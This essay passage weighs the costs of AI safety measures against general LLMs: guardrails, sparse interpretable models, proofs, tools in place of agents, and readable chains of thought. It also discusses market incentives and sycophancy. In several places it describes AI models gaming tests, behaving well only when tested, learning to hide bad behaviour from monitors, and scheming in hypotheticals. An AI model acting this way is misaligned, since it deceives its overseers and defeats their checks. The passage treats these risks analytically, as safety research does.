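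The steps that took OpenAI nine months for GPT-3 had to happen largely in sequence. The team collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on them, asked people to compare its outputs, trained a second model to predict those preferences, used that model for reinforcement learning, and had people evaluate the result. Each step also needed debugging. Hiring more people would therefore not shorten the delay in proportion, and a company also gives up the revenue it could have earned during the delay.

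### The full cost of a deployment

A 7% increase in computing power may be a small part of what a safeguard costs, or a small price for what it saves. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way to count the rest. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. It is a proposal for keeping accounts and comes with no measurements of real systems. The expected cost of a request is:

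- cost = c + q_r × c_r + q_h × c_h + the sum of p × L over each kind of failure

The first answer costs c. A retry happens with probability q_r and costs c_r, and a human review happens with probability q_h and costs c_h. Each kind of failure has a probability p and causes a loss L.

Suppose a company runs a customer service assistant whose answers cost 1 cent each (all numbers here are invented). Without safeguards, 5% of requests need a second attempt, 1% need human review, which costs $2 each time, and one in 1,000 leads to a failure that costs $50. Safeguards add 7% to the computing cost, double the rates of retries and human review, and cut failures to one in 5,000.

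| Cost per request, in cents | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Retries | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Human review | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Expected failures | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 8.05 | 6.18 |

The safeguards save almost 2 cents per request. The extra computing power adds little to the cost, and the extra reviews cost nearly 30 times as much. But if the company bears only $5 of each $50 loss, the safeguards raise its own cost per request by 49%, from 3.55 cents to 5.28 cents. For this reason, Abbas and colleagues want L to include the harm to everyone affected. Otherwise, a system can look efficient when the people it harms have no claim against the company.

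RADE then subtracts the cost from the value of the work that the system completes correctly, so wrongful refusals also reduce the result. If each useful answer in the example is worth 50 cents, losing four in every 100 to wrongful refusals would cancel the saving. The refusals cost the company little directly, but customers then have to do the work themselves.

Some harms, such as a fatal medical error, have no sensible price. For each of these, Abbas and colleagues would set a maximum probability instead of inventing a sum, and rule out any system that exceeds it, however profitable. This seems right for catastrophic risks too, but someone would have to choose the maximum and estimate the probability, and estimating is much harder for a disaster that has never happened than for a mistaken refund.

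### The sizes side by side

The table compares the main measurements, along with Leike's estimates for OpenAI.

| Safeguard and source | Model | Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals, Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Three reasoning tests | 63.4 | 32.5 | −30.9 points |
| Refusals with long reasoning, Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Three reasoning tests | 63.4 | 56.3 | −7.1 points |
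| Existing safety examples, Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 18.5 to 40.7 | −39.3 to −17.1 points |
| Examples in the model's own words, Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 42.3 to 48.7 | −15.5 to −9.1 points |
| SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek, 7B | Five ability tests | 65.5 | 64.8 | −0.7 points |
| SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek, 7B | Wrongful refusals | 4.7% | 47.7%, or 22.3% with harmless examples | +43.0 or +17.7 points |
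| SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | General knowledge | 86.6 | 85.3 | −1.3 points |
| UpSafe°C, Sun, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Operations | 1.93 trillion | 2.07 trillion | +7.3% |
| UpSafe°C, Sun, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Hard harmless requests answered in full | 71.6% | 60.2% | −11.4 points |
| SafeRI, Ma and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Three ability tests | 67.9 | 67.6 | −0.2 points |
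| SafeRI, Ma and colleagues | Image-and-text model | Time per answer, 20 harmful requests | 7.5 s | 8.9 s | +18.7% |
| Human feedback, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* | InstructGPT | Development cost | – | – | 5–20% of GPT-3's (a guess) |
| Human feedback, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* | GPT-3, then later models | Time before release | – | – | 9 months, then 3 |

A developer that chooses its method carefully can apparently avoid most of the loss in ability. It still faces more wrongful refusals, some extra computing power or delay, and staff costs. The 7.3% for UpSafe°C is a little below the 10% that Leike thought might be too much in a competitive market, and SafeRI's delay is above it. These burdens could tempt a developer to skimp on safety, but for most products they look too small to make it abandon general LLMs for a new design.

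These costs are for today's safeguards, and nobody has shown that those safeguards would be enough for more capable systems. Today's results are also less complete than the safety scores suggest. For example, Sun, Yu and colleagues had another AI model rate each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and counted everything except a 5 as safe.

The tests also mostly measure whether a model refuses requests that people already recognise as harmful. They would not catch a coding assistant that cheats by deleting a test that its code fails. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse effectively, and they suggest that safety training may mainly activate knowledge the model already has. If they are right, refusal takes little training because the model has already learned from its pre-training text what people consider harmful. But that text can't have taught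 it which of its own 100,000-line programs contain a flaw that no person has noticed.

Leike expected developers to need other AI systems to help check work that people struggle to evaluate. If the checker has to be as capable as the model it checks, the cost could be closer to the doubling Bengio accepted for an equal guardrail than to UpSafe°C's 7%.

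## What interpretable, proven and non-agent designs cost

If checking a more capable model nearly doubles the bill, developers will have more reason to consider other designs. One is Scientist AI, which Bengio expects to cost about as much as a general LLM. Researchers have also built models whose workings people can read, tried to prove systems safe mathematically, proposed tools that answer questions without acting, and argued for keeping a model's reasoning in ordinary words. These designs provide different kinds of safety. The readable models have the clearest cost figures, which vary enormously.

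### Models with most connections removed

Each weight in a neural network sets how strongly one internal number affects another. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every weight is in use, so each number depends on many others and can help represent many unrelated ideas. Even people with access to the weights usually can't tell what a given one is for.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections tends to have a simpler function, which is easier to work out.

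Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a set level. The remaining parts, called a circuit, were about 16 times smaller than the circuit from a dense model of similar overall ability. The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the string.

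Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a failure. One model calculates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. The same method also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The design doesn't prevent harmful behaviour, but it could help people find the cause before the behaviour appears.

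Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as dense models of comparable ability. If a dense model needed $200 million of computing power to train, a sparse one would need $20 billion to $200 billion, and each answer to a customer would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much.

Some of this is due to the chips. Nvidia's H100 has special circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered weights do not form solid blocks, so the chip can either multiply mostly zeros at full speed or skip the zeros at about a sixteenth of that speed. Skipping is faster when fewer than 1% of the weights are in use, but the team's training method could not yet benefit from this, partly because it still calculated updates for the zero weights.

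Better software should therefore reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect it to close completely, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring that can send any weight anywhere. Advances that help dense models equally will not narrow the gap. To close a hundredfold gap, sparse models would have to double in efficiency between six and seven times while dense models stayed the same.

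The models are also still very small. Widening a network while keeping the number of surviving weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to read. But the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of surviving weights, and interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. That may make the models quicker to interpret, but it doesn't change the amount of computing they need.

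Using a sparse model to study a dense model would cost less than using it as a replacement. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with components that translate between them, and changed the dense model's output by adjusting a single readable part of the sparse one. They suggest doing this for a narrow subject such as deception. If a small dense model costing a 10,000th as much as the main one could handle that subject, a sparse version costing 1,000 times as much as the small model would add 10% to the main model's cost. So far, they have tried this only on simple coding tasks.

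### Models with labelled concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, reports a far smaller cost, though all of its figures are its own claims. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Just before the model outputs words, an added component rewrites the network's internal state as a sum. Some terms are concepts with human labels, such as Mediterranean cuisine, from a library of more than 33,000. Others are concepts that the model found without labels, and a remainder covers the rest.

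In the model's last step, each possible word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these terms. If the cuisine concept added three points to the score for "olive" and everything else added one, a user could see why the word came up. The user could also make "olive" less likely by reducing the concept's contribution, without retraining the model.

The component accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Doubling a network's width doubles the size of the component but roughly quadruples the rest, so the component's share falls as models grow. It was about 89% for a network of 10 million parameters, and Madsen and colleagues project less than 1% for the largest systems. Their formula for training compute doesn't include labelling the training text. They built a separate system for that, which marked concepts in more than a trillion tokens.

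Besides adding parameters, the component might make the model less accurate. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, varying the computing power by a factor of about 1,000. They conclude that the component causes a small penalty that stays fixed as computing power increases. Guide Labs' website summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes the two kinds of model as improving at the same rate.

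For models that predict the next word, ten times as much computing power reduced the prediction error by about 13% without the component and 15% with it. If that continued, the readable models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones, but Madsen and colleagues give a more likely explanation for the difference. They suggest that the concept library overwhelms their smallest models, which makes the later improvement look steeper than it is. The results are decent evidence that the penalty does not grow over this range, but they do not establish how much more computing power a readable model needs to match an ordinary one.

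The comparison of Steerling-8B with six other open models does not isolate the effect of the concept component either, because the developers used different training data and the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven tests, and the others ranged from 48.2 to 67.3. Guide Labs says that Steerling beat the models trained with comparable amounts of compute. It did beat two of the three that used about twice as much, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of a school mathematics test, on which it scored 44.4 and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. Both had higher averages than Steerling on the other six tests. The third, LLaDA 8B, averaged 61.8 on all seven, and like Steerling it fills in masked words instead of always writing from left to right.

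Steerling's explanations are also much shallower than those of a sparse model. About 88% of the strength of its output scores comes through the concept component, but that figure includes the unlabelled concepts, and the layers below the component are as hard to read as in any other model. A user might learn that the concept "finance" led to a recommendation without learning why the network activated "finance". A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, warns that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts do not drive its decisions. This worry is partly addressed by the exact sum, in which each term does affect the output, but a term's label may not describe it accurately.

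### Proving code and proving networks

A person who can read a model still has to judge whether what they read is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, sets a stricter standard. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, which is a mathematical description of how its actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification within that world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not. For a power grid, the world model might cover how electricity flows and demand varies, and the specification might allow at most a one in 10,000 chance of a blackout each year.

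The nearest existing achievement is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, which took roughly 20 person-years to prove correct. The proof has grown to some 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. The proof rules out crashes caused by the code. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other proven components held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

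AI can now find many such proofs. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 explained proof steps from seL4, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems whose proofs they had left out of the training. The best earlier result, with GPT-4, was 27.06%, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly. The model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security projects outside seL4.

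Proving half the theorems saves less than half the work. The model received each theorem along with the relevant definitions and results that people had already proved. In a new project, someone also has to decide what to prove and come up with those intermediate results, and the theorems the model can't prove are probably harder than average. Suppose this preparation takes 8 of the 20 person-years, and the theorems the model can prove take 3 of the other 12. The model would then save 15% of the work.

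*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that two general reasoning models failed to prove an seL4 theorem that experts prove in three steps. The models recognised the project but misused one of its specialised commands. The paper instead uses a fine-tuned model to propose each step, while other software repairs errors and discards dead ends. Proof-checking software accepts only valid proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that found them. These results are from early 2026, and leading models may already do better.

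AI has also made writing code cheaper. Ammann cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program on its own, which would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Proving that much code correct by hand would take about 37 person-years at the rate achieved for the seL4 kernel. The comparison is rough because kernel code is harder than most, but it shows how proof could become cheaper and still grow more expensive relative to writing code.

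Proving a large neural network harmless differs from proving seL4 correct in two ways. First, people wrote seL4 in pieces with stated purposes, while nobody wrote an LLM's billions of weights, and no particular group of them has the stated purpose of keeping it honest. Second, seL4's correctness is a property of the program, such as never letting one application write to another's memory without permission, while the harm an LLM's words cause depends on who reads them and what the reader does next. Even a perfect mathematical description of the network would only establish which words it produces in response to which prompts. A proof of harmlessness would therefore also need a reliable model of human behaviour and a formal definition of harm, and nobody has either.

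The task is more realistic for a small network that controls physical equipment. Ammann thinks a direct proof that such a network keeps a power grid stable may still be out of reach, and suggests using a certificate instead. We can show that a ball in a bowl will come to rest by showing that it keeps losing energy, without tracing every path it could take. Similarly, a second network can learn to give each state of the grid an energy-like number, and the verifier checks that the controller always brings the number down. Finding a suitable certificate is difficult, but checking one is much easier. The guarantee still depends on how accurate the mathematical model of the grid is.

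The general LLM can remain unproven while the proof covers something it produces. For example, an LLM could write a firewall and a proof that the firewall meets its specification, and a small trusted program would check the proof before anyone installed the firewall. If the specification was right, the firewall would be sound even if the LLM was untrustworthy. This is an advantage for code, but there is no equivalent for legal advice or a persuasive essay.

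### Safeguarded AI changes course

The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

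Faster AI progress changed that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a competition to choose a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the abilities the team would have worked on. The £18 million set aside for the team went to proof software instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later dropped a planned round of funding for applications such as energy and transport, and focused mainly on cybersecurity. It had hoped to offer a safer alternative to general chat systems, but companies had released powerful AI openly sooner than it expected.

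By May 2026, Ammann had taken over as director and thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to help society withstand AI's dangers, for example by making software harder to attack. This may well be the best use of the remaining money, but it will not measure how much more a guaranteed safe system costs than a general LLM on the same task, which a developer would need to know.

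Delay seems to be the larger obstacle. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind prefers methods that fit current training. They thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that it was unclear whether approaches with stronger guarantees would be ready by then. In Kokotajlo's terms, proofs may fail on date, arriving too late even if they eventually become affordable.

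### Tools in place of agents

A tool answers a question and stops, whereas an agent chooses and carries out a series of actions. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that very advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a limited task, rather than one agent with broad goals. One service could design a drug while another looks for side effects. People would get the benefits without handing over control, because no single system would need to pursue a long-term goal.

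The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He thought agents would beat tools commercially because they do not have to wait for a person to approve each action. He also expected agents to become more capable, since a system that can choose its own experiments and decide how long to think learns more from the same effort.

To illustrate how much time waiting for approval could add, suppose a task takes 200 steps of two seconds each, and a person needs 30 seconds to approve a step. These times are invented.

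| Approvals by a person | Time at 2 seconds a step | Compared with the agent | Time at 0.2 seconds a step | Compared with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (an agent) | 6.7 minutes | – | 40 seconds | – |
| The five riskiest steps | 9.2 minutes | 1.4 times | 3.2 minutes | 4.8 times |
| Every step | 107 minutes | 16 times | 101 minutes | 151 times |

Requiring approval only for a few important steps removes most of the delay, but it also gives the system more freedom. As AI gets faster, the same five approvals take up a larger share of the total time. This strengthens Gwern's commercial argument, unless people can delegate the approvals to another AI system they trust.

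Events up to 2026 mostly support him. Bengio, who began with a non-agent design, now plans an agent because customers want one. Ammann says AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and ARIA is designing its proof software for fleets of these agents. Since even safety researchers are planning around agents, a company that sold only tools would probably give up a large part of the market.

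Drexler's idea still works where the valuable part of a job is a single difficult prediction. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Shah and colleagues say its intuitive grasp of them far exceeds any human's. It is useful without running a laboratory. For such tasks a specialised tool can cost less than a general agent, which would make the efficiency gap negative.

A tool can also lose its safety after it is sold, because a customer can turn it into a simple agent. The customer can do this with a short program that repeatedly asks an LLM what to do next, carries out the suggestion and reports the result back. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit what the tool can do or how people use it, and either restriction could reduce sales.

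### Keeping reasoning in words

Reasoning systems write out their steps in a chain of thought, which people or a monitoring program can inspect. Producing this text adds little to a developer's costs today because the systems already use it to solve problems. Inspecting it also fits Google DeepMind's strategy, in which Shah and colleagues treat monitoring as a second line of defence in case training fails to produce an aligned model.

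The alternative to written reasoning is latent reasoning, in which the model passes its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while 4,000 internal numbers of 16 bits each could in principle hold 64,000 bits. A model probably cannot use all that capacity, but it may need fewer steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes this as trading a readable chain for efficiency.

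The efficiency lost by keeping reasoning readable is uncertain, especially for leading models. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer. If latent reasoning took only 200 steps, the readable version would need 5.5 times as many steps in total. If it took 1,500 steps, the readable version would need only 29% more. Both cases are hypothetical, and a developer would need to measure the two designs at equal accuracy to know which case is closer to the truth.

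Monitoring would still be possible with latent reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* mentions an experiment by Ramjee in which a detector that read a model's internal states found misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. The researchers had planted the bad behaviour, which may have made it easier to find. Others have trained decoders that turn the internal states back into text, or have partly recovered a model's steps in solving mathematical problems. A developer that relied on such methods would have to subtract their cost from whatever latent reasoning had saved.

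Written reasoning can also become less useful while remaining text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (whether an ordinary person can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). A complete argument in a language the user cannot read has full coverage but no legibility. Neither quality guarantees an honest account because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, a chain of thought may give a plausible reason that has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

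*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that models' reasoning may be drifting away from readable language. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish evidence on legibility, but they define and test it differently, so outsiders cannot easily compare their results. The paper proposes a common legibility score from 0 to 4, assigned by an AI grader that researchers would first calibrate against human ratings.

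Keeping a model's reasoning honest may also require developers to give up a convenient way to correct the model. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor spots bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor out of training. A developer under competitive pressure could easily train with the monitor anyway and accept that it becomes less reliable, or switch to latent reasoning altogether. Customers who see only the final answers might notice no change except faster responses.

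### Which gaps have narrowed

The table separates costs that come from systems people have built from those that are projections or hopes. "Measured" includes figures that developers report about their own systems.

| Design | Cost or gap | Kind of figure | Has it narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of a dense model | Measured, on small Python models | No reduction reported. Wider models are easier to read for their ability |
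| Labelled concepts, Madsen and colleagues | 4% of parameters at 8 billion | Measured by the maker | Yes, from 89% at 10 million |
| Labelled concepts in the largest models, Madsen and colleagues | Under 1% of parameters | Estimate by the maker | Expected to keep shrinking |
| Labelled concepts, lost ability, Madsen and colleagues | A "small, fixed" offset | Measured by the maker, on small models | Did not grow with scale, but its exact size is unclear |
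| Proven code, Zhang and colleagues | About 20 person-years for 8,700 lines | Measured, for seL4 | Probably, since AI finds more proofs, but nobody has measured the labour saved |
| Guaranteed safe AI, Ammann | No figure for replacing a general LLM | Promise | Unknown. Agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely |
| Tools with human approval | 1.4 to 151 times as long | Invented example | Probably widening as agents get faster |
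| Written reasoning instead of latent reasoning | 1.3 to 5.5 times as many steps | Invented example | Unknown |

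## Whether an unsafe system can still be sold

Customers have no reason to pay extra for a readable model, a guardrail or a mathematical proof if they are just as happy without them. In the earlier worked example, the developer's choice depended on how much an unaligned product would sell for, and the market argument assumes that it would sell for very little. That is likely when buyers can see the fault and suffer from it themselves, but less likely when the fault is hidden, when it hurts somebody else, or when buyers like the faulty version.

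### Faults that buyers can and cannot see

A customer whose coding assistant deletes a folder of files will probably find out the same day. Customers also notice wrong answers and ignored instructions quickly if they know enough to check. These faults make a product less valuable, so developers work hard to remove them.

The tests a buyer is likely to run can miss other faults too. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but a buyer comparing benchmark scores would have seen little difference between them and more reliable models. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaved well only during tests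 could pass both the developer's checks and the customer's trial.

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes how companies could remove the visible faults in AI systems and leave the hidden ones. In his story, early customer service systems give false information, explain how to break the law or insult people. Developers penalise such answers in training, and the problems become much rarer. Some observers conclude that the market has taken care of safety. Later, more capable systems fake research data to win approval, or steal money when told to earn it. Developers penalise this too, and the incidents become rarer. But the penalties could teach the system either to stop stealing or to hide it, as in training against a chain-of-thought monitor.

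A good safety record is weak evidence of whether a system has learned honesty or concealment. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that it has learned concealment, and that a concealing system would get through a year without a known incident 90% of the time, compared with 95% for an honest one. A clean year would then lower the chance of concealment only from 20% to about 19%. Karnofsky means his story to illustrate a possibility, not to prove that it will happen, but it describes a fault that ordinary commercial testing could make harder to find.

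AI Impacts raised a similar objection with Shah in 2019, that developers might mistake an early attempt at deception for an ordinary error, then release a bigger system that deceives them successfully. Shah expected people to notice milder deception first. He replied that if an AI system hid information, they would wonder why it was missing and investigate. But he admitted that they might not realise the system was hiding it on purpose, and said he had no particular argument that this couldn't happen.

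In an interview with 80,000 Hours that, according to Wiblin, took place in December 2025, Shah accepted that a system might behave well until it had enough power to succeed, so safety methods would have to keep working past that point. But he doubted that training would normally produce such a patient system. Developers might reward a model for its results over a week or a month, so a model that learned to cheat would most likely cheat to get a high score at the end of that period. Taking over the world requires a much longer plan. Shah thought short-term cheating could develop into long-term scheming, but he did not expect it to by default.

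This is a good reason to think that the most dangerous hidden fault may be uncommon, and people did discover the agent incidents of 2026. It gives less support to the market argument, which depends on customers recognising a fault before they buy. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that problems seem particularly likely once AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hide what they do. If he is right, a customer's good experience with an earlier model is weak evidence that its successor is safe.

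### Harm that falls on somebody else

Buyers may also know about a fault and not mind it. If someone uses an AI tool to make a fake sexual image of a classmate, the tool has done what its user wanted, and the classmate suffers. Bengio and colleagues use non-consensual images as an example of an externality. They add that companies have less incentive to prevent harm when it is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

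*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same idea to work that nobody has checked. An AI agent can produce work that looks useful but consumes resources without doing what people wanted. A company gains from releasing such work quickly, while other people may bear much of the risk. The paper's main remedy is to make the company liable for the resulting harm.

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that people may use AI systems that pose an extinction risk even if they know about the danger and care about it. In one of her examples, a person who believes that AI lawyers and similar systems are gradually taking power away from humanity must choose between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. Hiring the AI lawyer once would contribute very little to that loss of power, while hiring the human would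 cost $9,900 more.

Her other main example concerns someone who could try to call off the largest AI project so far, but would end their career by trying. They think there is a 1% chance that its model threatens humanity. If they value humanity's future ten times as much as their career, the expected loss from going ahead is 1% of ten careers, or a tenth of a career. That is less than the whole career they would lose by trying to stop the project, so they go ahead. If they also think there is a 90% chance that someone else would build an equally dangerous model anyway, the loss they could prevent falls to a hundredth of a career.

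With a 10% risk and no likely replacement, the same person would be indifferent between stopping and going ahead. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for risks that are small, distant or shared among many decision-makers. She thinks such cases would be common, partly because the disaster might come decades after the decisions that caused it. That makes Shah's point about developers fearing for their own lives less reassuring, because some could expect to enjoy the profits for a long time.

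Competition can have the opposite effect when the customer bears the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give bad legal advice about a cancellation. The agencies, not the provider, pay for such accidents.

The table applies Tsoy's profit formula to invented numbers for two agencies that sell similar trips (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1). No customer would pay more than 100 for a trip, and each trip costs an agency 50, including accidents and the fee for the language model. Safety training would reduce this cost to 45. Profits are shown before paying for the training, relative to a starting level of 100.

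| Agencies that buy safety training | First agency's profit | Second agency's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first | 136 | 87 |
| Both | 121 | 121 |

If the training costs 25, each agency is better off buying it whatever the other does. So both buy it and end up with 96 each, slightly less than if neither had. Competition here pushes companies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits, which is the reverse of the race argument.

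The provider may still spend too little on safety. Suppose safety work would cost it 30 and save its customers 40 in total, but it could recover only half of that saving through higher fees. It would lose 10 by doing the work. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and the agencies in the model care about accidents only because accidents cost them money.

### What buyers choose

Large companies say they care a great deal about risks to themselves. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports the polling company's July survey of 3,003 US business decision makers and names no outside sponsor. Among the 500 respondents at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called accuracy very important when deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. For security, privacy and data handling, the figure was 75%, compared with 73% for legal, risk and compliance requirements and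 52% for total cost.

The reasons companies gave for actual changes are more informative than survey ratings of importance, because respondents can easily call everything important. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI arrangements in the past year, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, while 22% gave lower cost. This supports the market argument in cases where a failure could hurt the buyer, such as a data leak. Harm to outsiders would matter under these criteria mainly when it created a legal problem for the company.

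Consumers do not necessarily use the assistant they trust most. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults who used AI assistants. Zou, who works for the company Profound, recruited them in June through the online panel Prolific and weighted the results to resemble the wider population of AI users. Among the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for only 7%.

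Many users may not know Claude well enough to trust it. Only 41% of people who had heard of Claude but did not use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, though people who already trust it may also be more likely to try it and keep it. Either way, trust does not measure safety. Privacy is also a different kind of protection from safety. Users valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, more than any other data-handling feature in the experiment.

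In late February 2026, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use. Claude then became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in a day after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, based on data from the analytics company Sensor Tower.

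A 295% increase means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, which could still be a small share of ChatGPT's users. Some people who uninstalled it may have been objecting to military work or to the government rather than choosing a safer product. Zou's survey found ChatGPT still well ahead about four months later. The government was also a large buyer, and it wanted fewer safeguards. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million.

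### When users reward the fault

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery under control.

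The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process. It released the model because of the users' favourable response. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

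OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI deserves credit for reversing the update quickly, and the episode suggests that wide use can expose a fault that tests miss. But OpenAI does not report losing sales in its account, and early users' preferences helped the faulty model reach the public.

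In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about personal conflicts 0.63 points higher for quality, and their stated likelihood of returning to the model was 0.82 points higher. Their willingness to repair the relationship was 1.34 points lower. These results complicate the argument that unsafe systems will be hard to sell, because the person on the other side of the conflict was not the customer.

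Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that more flattery can put users off. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, which tended to support their first inclination, and others to a version that supported it much more. Participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary chatbot still moved people's choices away from their first inclination on average, apparently because it also gave them useful information.

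The two studies may be compatible. The 2025 study compared flattering answers with answers that avoided flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical amount of flattery with a larger one. People may like some flattery but dislike too much, and they may want more of it when asking about a quarrel than about an investment. If so, customer preferences would discourage extreme flattery but not the amount most people enjoy.

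### Driverless cars

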